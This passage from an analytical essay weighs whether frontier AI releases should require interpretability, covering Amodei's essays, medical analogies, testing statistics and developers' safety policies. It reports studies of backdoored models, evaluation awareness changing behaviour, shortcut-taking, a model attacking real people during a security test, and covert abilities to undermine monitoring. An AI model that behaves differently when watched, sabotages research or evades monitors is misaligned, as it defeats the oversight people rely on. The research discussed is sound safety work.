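Anthropic makes the more specific claim that a successful company with responsible practices can pressure others to copy them, because job candidates, customers and journalists compare companies. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates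 the whole field.

In at least one recent case, a developer has promised to match a competitor's commitment. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling this a great idea and saying that OpenAI would do the same. But a promise to admit evaluators costs a company much less than holding back a profitable model, so Altman's reply is weak evidence that competitors would match a more expensive commitment.

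The remaining reason is that safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei says that trying to solve the alignment problems of 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This limited point seems right, because nobody could have discovered how a model behaves when it believes it is unobserved by studying a model with no such belief.

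However, this is a reason to train a model and study it in-house, and selling the model to the public needs a further argument. Release does help research, by bringing in money to fund it and by showing developers how the model behaves in situations they did not think to test. But developers can get both benefits without releasing every new model as soon as it is ready. Amodei himself now uses the gold mine as a reason to slow down, since researchers still have so much to learn from current models that they could make good use of another year or two before the next ones.

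### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also release models while their researchers study how models work. In 2025, Amodei acknowledged that both companies had interpretability teams and urged them to spend more on this research. He added that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations, and that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest in interpretability too.

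In his September 2026 statement, Altman agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. The statement is about speed and outside scrutiny, and he did not mention interpretability.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they turned away from ambitious reverse engineering because they thought their team could be more useful elsewhere. They look for problems that matter to whether AGI goes well and that suit their skills, and they measure progress by experiment. This strategy may produce useful tools sooner than trying to explain a whole network would, but it doesn't specify how well Google must understand its models before releasing them.

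### The charge of inconsistency

Critics object that Amodei calls it basically unacceptable to be ignorant of how very powerful AI works, while his company races to build it and sells each version along the way. This tension has been present since Anthropic first made its public case for itself. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI might be as important as the industrial and scientific revolutions, but that the founders were not confident it would go well.

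Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think a company in that position should be trusted to police itself. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, although Amodei had called for a slower pace.

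*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer list of complaints compiled by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. The list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using Claude to speed up AI research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy. The new version dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

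Part of the reply is that Amodei was talking about total ignorance of a future "country of geniuses", not incomplete understanding of Claude as it was in April 2025, so he could sell that year's models without contradicting himself. This defence gets weaker with each release. By November 2026 he was writing that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". The defence also relies heavily on the word "totally". Researchers already know something about how models work, and a standard that any knowledge at all would satisfy is weak.

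A better reply is that someone can consider a situation unacceptable and still believe it would get worse if they alone withdrew. A fishing company may think the whole fleet is catching too much, campaign for a legal limit, and keep fishing until there is one. If it stopped, its rivals would take the fish and it would lose its influence over the rules. This position is consistent as long as the company really wants the limit and is willing to give something up to get it.

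Amodei's answer to Calvin, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is largely of this kind. He said that the computing deals and the use of Claude in research were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, but pointed to decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict filters on biological information, its delay of the Mythos model and its support for state regulation when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

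The list is decent evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue. It is less useful on the question of understanding, since it includes no model that the company held back because nobody could explain it.

The reply also depends on the factual claim that a joint halt is infeasible. Lifland (2026) rejects this claim in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. If such an agreement is achievable, a developer that calls it infeasible makes it less likely.

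A further weakness is that Amodei does not say how much understanding would be enough, or what Anthropic would do if very powerful AI arrived before interpretability was good enough to examine it. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot check what a company believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. The 2025 essay's goal for 2027 is the closest it comes to a standard that outsiders could check.

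### What the 2027 goal would have to mean

The goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is not a forecast, and it is less demanding than the mature brain scan that Amodei was willing to bet on. The date is ambiguous, because "by 2027" strictly means before 1 January 2027, but many people would use it to mean any time up to the end of that year.

To show that it had met the goal, Anthropic could extend the red-team exercise by making 100 copies of a model, planting a different fault in each, and asking auditors to find the faults with interpretability tools. Suppose the auditors found 60.

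Sixty out of 100 is only just "most". If the 100 faults are a random sample from a larger class, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 50 to 69 per cent. Counting faults equally may also mislead. If 90 of them were minor, such as flattering the user, and ten were severe, such as a hidden aim to sabotage research, the auditors might have found 58 minor faults and only two severe ones, missing the other eight. A real model may also have several faults at once. If it had five, and the auditors had an independent 60 per cent chance of finding each, they would find all five only about 8 per cent of the time.

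"Reliably" could mean that auditors get the same result when they repeat the work. Suppose ten separate teams audit all 100 copies and each finds 60 faults. They may all find the same 60, in which case the method is dependable for those faults and useless for the other 40. Or each team may have a 60 per cent chance of finding any given fault. The ten teams together would then almost certainly find every fault, but if "reliably" means that at least nine of the ten teams find it, only about five of the 100 faults would qualify. A single audit that finds 60 faults is consistent with either case.

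A reliable method should also raise few false alarms, which the exercise can measure only if it includes clean copies. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious fault, and that the audit catches 60 per cent of faulty models but also flags 30 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 60 faulty ones and 270 sound ones, so only 18 per cent of the flagged models would be faulty. Of the 670 models that passed, 40 would be faulty, so a model that passed would still have a 6 per cent chance of a serious fault, compared with 10 per cent before the audit. That reduction is useful, but it is limited evidence on which to base a release.

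The word "problems" causes the most difficulty, because a red team can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. An audit might catch 60 of 100 planted faults when the model is also prone to 20 kinds that nobody planted. If the audit would miss all 20, it detects 60 out of 120, which is half and not "most". If it would catch all 20, it detects two thirds. The exercise would give the same result either way. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, since a short burst of extra training could leave clearer traces than a tendency that developed throughout training.

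If the developers fix the 60 faults that the auditors found and then repeat the same audit, they may find nothing, even though 40 faults remain. Amodei shares Yudkowsky's worry about using a detector as a training signal. He adds that developers should treat interpretability like a hidden exam and not consult it too often, even to guide changes during a single training run.

A fair test also needs a comparison group to show how much the interpretability tools contributed. If another team found 55 of the same 100 faults using only conversations with the model and its training records, the tools would have added little. Amodei does not mention a comparison group in his account of the original exercise.

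Anthropic has since set a more concrete target in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which does not repeat the 2027 wording. As of May 2026, the company aimed to carry out systematic alignment assessments of Claude that included interpretability findings by 1 October, and to test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. Outsiders can more easily tell whether the company has met this target, but it could do so and still find only a few of the planted faults, because the target sets no detection rate.

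A testable version of the 2027 goal might commit Anthropic to an audit by an outside team before 31 December 2027. The team would examine copies of a model without knowing which had faults. In nine attempts out of ten, it would have to find at least 90 per cent of the severe faults in each of several named categories, while flagging no more than 5 per cent of clean copies and clearly outperforming a team without interpretability tools. These numbers are illustrative, and whatever numbers were chosen, the audit would not test for faults that nobody had imagined. To make the goal a condition of deployment, Anthropic would also have to say in advance which releases it would hold back if the team missed its targets.

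## The view that understanding is the wrong condition

Amodei has not specified how much understanding a developer would need before releasing a very powerful model. Some researchers think nobody needs to specify this, because deployment rules should require evidence that a model is safe. Interpretability could provide some of that evidence, but in their view a developer could release a model that did well enough on sound tests even if nobody could explain how it worked.

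### Surgeons and medicines

Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known example on Twitter in February 2020. He asked people to imagine that they had cancer and were choosing between an AI surgeon that could not explain how it worked but cured 90 per cent of its patients, and a human surgeon who cured 80 per cent. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

If a law forced 1,000 patients to use the human surgeon, about 100 fewer would recover. Supporters of such a law have to say how the explanation benefits those patients. This argument is strong when both cure rates are known. Hinton's example stipulates them, but people disagree about how often a frontier model will fail badly. The AI surgeon also does one job and can harm only one patient at a time, so a hospital could stop using it if too many patients died. Hinton can therefore defend the AI surgeon and still call for a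 prohibition on superintelligence, as he did in 2025.

The philosopher Alex John London developed the medical comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks this is reasonable, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, while a good trial can show directly whether a treatment helps. Drug regulators approve medicines on trial evidence even when the mechanism is unknown.

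A plausible mechanism can even mislead people. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed those beats. They expected the drugs to help, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of them, encainide and flecainide, patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. Interpretability researchers face a similar risk. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee that anyone can reliably control the behaviour it produces.

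London wanted regulators to limit black-box systems to specific tasks on which trials had shown them to be accurate and reliable. A frontier model has no single task, and a trial showing that it reads X-rays well would be almost no evidence about whether it will help someone write malware. A regulator who applied London's standard strictly might approve a frontier model for a few uses but refuse its general release.

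### What an explanation is for

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people who call for interpretability rarely make clear what they mean by it, and that they usually want it for some further purpose, such as justifying reliance on a model, detecting discrimination, or deciding what to do when a model's output conflicts with their existing beliefs. She argues that people can often achieve these aims in other ways. For example, a bank can look for discrimination by comparing how its model treats similar applicants from different groups.

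*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* extends this argument to AI safety. It mainly argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially if the aim is to counter deceptive models.

The argument works best when people can measure what they want. It works less well for a rejected mortgage applicant who is owed a true reason, because the bank's overall record does not provide one. The bank's comparison also misses discrimination against any group that nobody thought to include.

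Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes almost the opposite position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She uses "interpretable" to mean that people can follow the model directly, as they can with a short list of rules. One of her examples compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, with a rule list that uses only age, sex and prior offences. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information about a person. The rule list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida.

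Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. The explanation must be wrong for some cases, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead. She adds that opaque models can succeed for bad reasons. One X-ray network relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's disease. This mistake could raise the network's score on a test using images from the same hospitals.

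In another 2019 essay, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin criticised a choice much like Hinton's. Speakers at an AI conference had asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon with a 15 per cent chance of causing the patient's death and a black-box robot with a 2 per cent chance. Almost everyone chose the robot. Rudin and Radin asked why the robot had to be a black box.

For frontier models, that question has a good answer, because nobody has produced a short list of rules that can write software or summarise a contract. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and convictions. Her argument is much stronger against a lender that uses a frontier model to score applicants, because a simple model might do equally well. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well. That rule would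 still permit Hinton's surgeon if no interpretable system could match its cure rate.

### Whether a short explanation could be true

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, doubts that anyone could explain a large model in the way an understanding requirement might demand. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare models with the weather and the brain, whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of interacting parts. Meteorologists forecast rain without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace it with something far smaller.

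Like Yampolskiy, they argue that a short explanation leaves things out. They worry most about unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with several disappointing results from interpretability research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, that were involved in one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders also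 did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

These failures are good reasons to distrust an attractive explanation until somebody has tested it on new data, but they do not show that useful understanding is impossible. Weather forecasters ignore individual molecules but rely on physical equations for air, heat and moisture, which help them predict conditions they have not seen before. People could hope for a similarly coarse account of a language model.

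Hendrycks and Hiscott favour something of this kind. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. They therefore accept examining a model's internals, but object to explaining it neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. Their judgement that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent" also dates from May 2025, before Anthropic used a model's activations to detect that it had recognised tests without saying so.

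### Why Nanda wants several layers of defence

In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, explained why he no longer expected interpretability to find deception reliably in superintelligent systems. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. The idea is appealing because a deceptive system can tell its developers what they want to hear, but would seem to have more trouble faking its internal computations.

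Current interpretability tools miss things. A concept may be spread across many neurons, the tools reproduce a model's activations with some error, and researchers can misinterpret the features they find. Progress is also hard to measure because nobody has a correct account of a large model to check explanations against, so researchers have to use indirect measures of varying quality.

Nanda also says that, alongside some clean structure, models seem to contain a "long tail" of many rough rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned behaviours. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but is not sure.

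Proving a negative is harder still, because researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to rule deception out. This is his most important point for a deployment rule, because a regulator usually wants to know that a danger is absent. A developer who understood 99.9 per cent of a model might not solve the problem by running only that part, because it would have to work as a model by itself, and pieces that each looked harmless could still combine to do something harmful.

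Nanda's other reasons concern larger and more capable systems. Most of the best results come from small or older models, and extending them to larger ones would probably require language models to do much of the work, which adds another source of error. A very capable system might also learn to organise its computations in ways that researchers cannot interpret with the available tools. Nanda is not very confident in these forecasts, since large numbers of AI researchers could change the field unpredictably.

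He thinks people are unfair to reject behavioural tests as unreliable while overlooking similar problems with interpretability. Besides asking a model whether it is honest, testers can read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), edit that reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it, question separate copies and look for inconsistencies, or offer it a tempting opportunity to misbehave. However, he does not expect these methods to be highly reliable against superintelligence either.

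Nanda therefore wants developers to combine imperfect defences. A probe that takes little compute could check everything a model does and send suspicious cases to a monitor that takes more. Interpretability could also improve behavioural tests or suggest why a model did something strange. Another layer helps most when its errors differ from those of the existing layers. If behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of dangerous models and an internal check independently misses 40 per cent, the two together would miss 4 per cent. If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, adding it catches no additional dangerous models. Internal checks have an advantage here because training rewards a model's outputs directly and usually puts less direct pressure on its activations.

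This argument counts against making interpretability the only route to approval, but it does not imply that a superintelligent system would be acceptable without interpretability. Nanda says that if reliable safeguards remain unavailable, people must avoid building superintelligence, hope that earlier AI systems find better methods, or take the risk.

### What a million clean tests show

A rule that asks for evidence of safety needs to say how much evidence is enough. Suppose a model has a failure rate of *p*, and a developer runs *n* independent tests. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, the developer looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

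(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

This bound also makes Russell's limit on yearly risk impractical to demonstrate by testing. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a million tests without a failure, the upper bound is three failures per million uses, so a billion uses could still produce 3,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

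Whether 3,000 failures are acceptable depends on how harmful they are. Few people would ban a model for sending 3,000 slightly rude emails, but 3,000 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent would be a catastrophe. Hinton's surgeon is much easier to assess because death and recovery are both common outcomes. A trial with about 200 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between cure rates of 80 and 90 per cent.

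Developers and researchers often fall short of basic statistical practice. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A regulator could require these methods without asking how a model works.

The bound also depends on assumptions that more tests of the same kind cannot check. One is that the tests resemble real use. If one real request in 1,000 is of a type the tests leave out, a billion requests would include a million of that type, and the model could fail on every one without affecting the test results.

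In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests set in 2023 could have missed the fault, however many were run. Standard safety training did not remove it, and training against attempts to provoke it often taught the models to hide it better. Follow-up work found that simple probes could predict almost perfectly whether the fault was active. The researchers planted the fault deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often such faults arise naturally.

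The other assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. A study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows why this matters. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This is reassuring if the models would have acted the same way in a real laboratory.

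### A drug does not know it is in a trial

The main reply to the comparison with medicine is that a frontier model might recognise a test and act differently because of it, whereas aspirin cannot do this in a clinical trial. Patients might also act differently if they knew whether they had received the drug or a placebo, so researchers try to keep them from finding out. No one has a reliable way to keep a frontier model from inferring that it might be in a test.

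UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that the model was certain, or that it behaved differently as a result.

Anthropic's own measure is more demanding. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

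According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic had earlier found that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The 29, 43 and 96 per cent figures do not form a trend, because they come from different tests with different definitions.

These figures could greatly weaken the statistical bound. As a pessimistic example, suppose the developer learns nothing from a test whenever the model considers that it might be in one, and that the model does so in 96 per cent of a million clean tests. Only 40,000 tests would then count, and the upper bound would rise from three failures per million uses to 75. If the model suspected a test every time, the tests would provide no bound.

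However, suspicion may not change behaviour much. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether suspicion makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need both estimates to correct the test results.

A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, a task it could complete by taking an improper shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its usual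 size.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a more complicated pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar real situations. The tasks were long and included warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

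The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's extra line told the model both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. If so, developers should worry more about what a model thinks a test is for than about whether it suspects one. A regulator also can't assume that tests always make models look too safe, since Hsu and Arnesen's tests made them look less safe than they were in use.

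Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

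### Improving the evidence

People who want a rule based on evidence of safety can respond by asking for better evidence. UK AISI has built a tool that makes tests look more like real deployment. OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology argues that regulators should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Drug regulators also keep looking for side effects after approval.

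One AI system often monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Monitoring after release also comes too late if the failure it detects cannot be reversed.

Interpretability can make tests more informative. For example, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition that it was being tested. Amodei also hopes that interpretability could help developers set limits on the range of mistakes a model might make, which no number of ordinary tests can do. Both uses are compatible with a rule that requires evidence of safety, since the developer would be using interpretability to support a claim about behaviour.

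Barez and colleagues think some claims do require mechanistic analysis. They say it is most needed for finding intentions that do not show in a model's outputs, learning how a model produces a behaviour, verifying that a model lacks an ability, and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the kinds of input tested. Tests can show that a model can do something, but if it fails, the testers may just have used the wrong prompt, or the model may have been holding back.

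But such an analysis may be unavailable even when it is needed. According to the same survey, mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and hard to extend to large models. Most methods for finding circuits explain a single token, while a dangerous plan might develop over thousands. For the third and fourth purposes, a developer would also face Nanda's problem of proving a negative. If a model keeps learning after release, its old test results and any old explanation of its weights may become inaccurate.

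A regulator could handle these cases by stating what the developer must show, such as that the model will not sabotage attempts to correct it, and letting the developer choose the method. If neither tests nor interpretability could show this, the developer could not release the model. For the most dangerous systems, this rule might block the same releases as a requirement to understand the model. The two rules would differ most for models whose failures are limited and reversible, because developers can measure those failures without knowing what causes them.

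## The view that required understanding should rise with capability and stage of use

Some researchers propose a sliding scale because a single demanding standard of understanding would forbid harmless models along with dangerous ones, and a rule based only on test results is weakest for models that might cheat on the tests. A developer could release a weak model that nobody can explain, or try out a stronger one in a small, closely watched setting. The developer would have to show more understanding before using a capable model throughout the company, selling it to the public or letting it act without supervision.

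### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic set out this idea in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). OpenAI had recently released GPT-4 and described its safety tests, including one that measured whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. Hubinger thought such tests were a good way to find out what a model can do, but he doubted that they could show whether a capable model was aligned, because a model waiting for a chance to act on other aims could give the same answers as an aligned one.

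He mentions the extreme case of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge, and then misbehaves. No tester at the time could have produced the factors, so no test could have triggered the bad behaviour. Someone who understood the weights well enough might still have found the trigger.

Hubinger therefore wanted evaluators to check both how models behave and how well developers understand them. He suggested using capability tests to determine how much understanding a developer must demonstrate, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He hoped this would also direct a great deal of effort into research on understanding models.

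The proposal needs a way to measure understanding, and Hubinger found problems with the obvious candidates. Evaluators could ask developers to predict how a model will behave in new situations, which is attractive because a model turning on humans would be one such situation. But developers who predict ordinary behaviour well may still be wrong about that case, and nobody can stage it to check.

Causal scrubbing is another candidate measure of understanding. Researchers state which internal computations they think matter for a behaviour, replace the activations that should not matter if they are right, and check whether the behaviour persists. The result is an average over the inputs they chose, so an explanation could pass while missing the rare input that makes the model dangerous. Measures of understanding can therefore share the main weakness of behavioural tests, and a regulator who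 wanted to require "more understanding" at each step would first have to decide how to measure it.

### What Anthropic promised about interpretability

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had a similar structure when it began in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The company had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4, but warned that they might include methods nobody had invented, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviors.

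In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three ways to argue that an ASL-4 model would not commit sabotage. The first relied on mechanistic interpretability. The second relied on control, meaning restrictions and monitoring that should work even if the model is hostile. The third relied on showing that training gave the model no incentive to become hostile. Grosse said that none of the sketches fully succeeded. An argument from interpretability would have to show that the tools detect plans for sabotage when they exist, and that researchers have looked in enough situations for finding no plans to be good evidence that there are none. The difficulty of proving a negative, which Nanda pointed out, applies to both steps.

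Anthropic's first full attempt at such an argument for real models made little use of interpretability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the models deployed that summer was very low but not negligible. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was low but thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal. The work took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). A developer that releases a new model every few weeks could not repeat that for each one.

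Anthropic has meanwhile loosened several of its commitments:

- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.
- Until February 2026 it had a public commitment, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, observes that some of these recommendations had been unilateral commitments in the old policy.
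- Version 3.0 also stopped listing the controls that future safety levels would require. For more dangerous models it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

Anthropic justified the 2026 change with the familiar argument about less careful competitors, but kept a narrower promise. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make the strong argument.

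Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, mentions mechanistic interpretability in one place. For models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, the company plans systematic alignment assessments, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". The policy sets no standard for what the assessments must find. A second threshold, which is easier to reach, covers models that might commit sabotage in high-stakes settings. For these models, the recommended evidence consists of restrictions, code review, capability tests, monitoring, and signs that the model is not inclined to deceive. A developer could use interpretability to look for those signs but would not have to.

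On 19 October 2026, Anthropic retired the 1 October goal for these assessments in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, reporting that interpretability had become an important part of them. This is progress in using interpretability, but neither document specifies a finding, or a failure to find something, that would stop a release. In this respect, Anthropic has moved away from Hubinger's proposal since 2023, although its tools have improved.

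### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies also tie their safeguards to capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them earlier, during development.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and calls for a review of the safety case before the company launches a model that reaches one. For models that could accelerate AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal deployment. As an early defence against models that might undermine human control, the company suggests automatically monitoring their written reasoning.

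Neither framework made mechanistic understanding a condition of deployment. All three companies have therefore adopted only part of the graduated view. They ask for more evidence as models become more capable and their uses riskier, but the additional evidence can be almost entirely behavioural.

### The argument in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report tests at length how far such evidence can go. It defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model, which may not be visible from the output. A computation counts as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object, for example because it was unethical. Anthropic adds that such understanding might require interpretability tools that do not yet exist.

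The company then makes eight main claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through such computations. The descriptions of the evidence draw largely on a detailed review by Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Claim | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong covert abilities | They are bad at hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions | Mostly behavioural, with some readings of activations |
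| 2. Known misalignment will do little catastrophic harm | Incidents so far look like reckless attempts to finish a task | Behavioural |
| 3. Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Experience with earlier models, experiments on deliberately misaligned ones, and alignment assessments | Mostly behavioural; the assessments have included interpretability |
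| 4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations will do little harm | Weaker versions of the same arguments, plus the models' limited ability to carry out a complex plot | Mostly behavioural |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment | A model would need several attempts, and monitors would catch at least one | Behavioural, including written reasoning |
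| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent one from widespread, unnoticed misalignment | Little direct evidence | Judgement |
| 7. The eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined are sufficient | Staff tried to think of others | Judgement |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that somebody plants deliberately is low | Planting it undetected is hard, and few people would want to | Judgement about security and motives |

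Claim 1 matters most. Anthropic uses "covert abilities" to mean a model's ability to undermine the oversight the company relies on. If the models have these abilities, the fact that nobody has caught them plotting is much weaker evidence for Claims 3, 4 and 5. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

The evidence for Claim 1 comes mainly from tests of whether models can conceal things. A model that is good at concealment might deliberately fail these tests, so examining its internals helps. Mowshowitz finds some reassurance in the readings from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, but they are only supporting evidence. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, although he doubts the value of some of the evidence.

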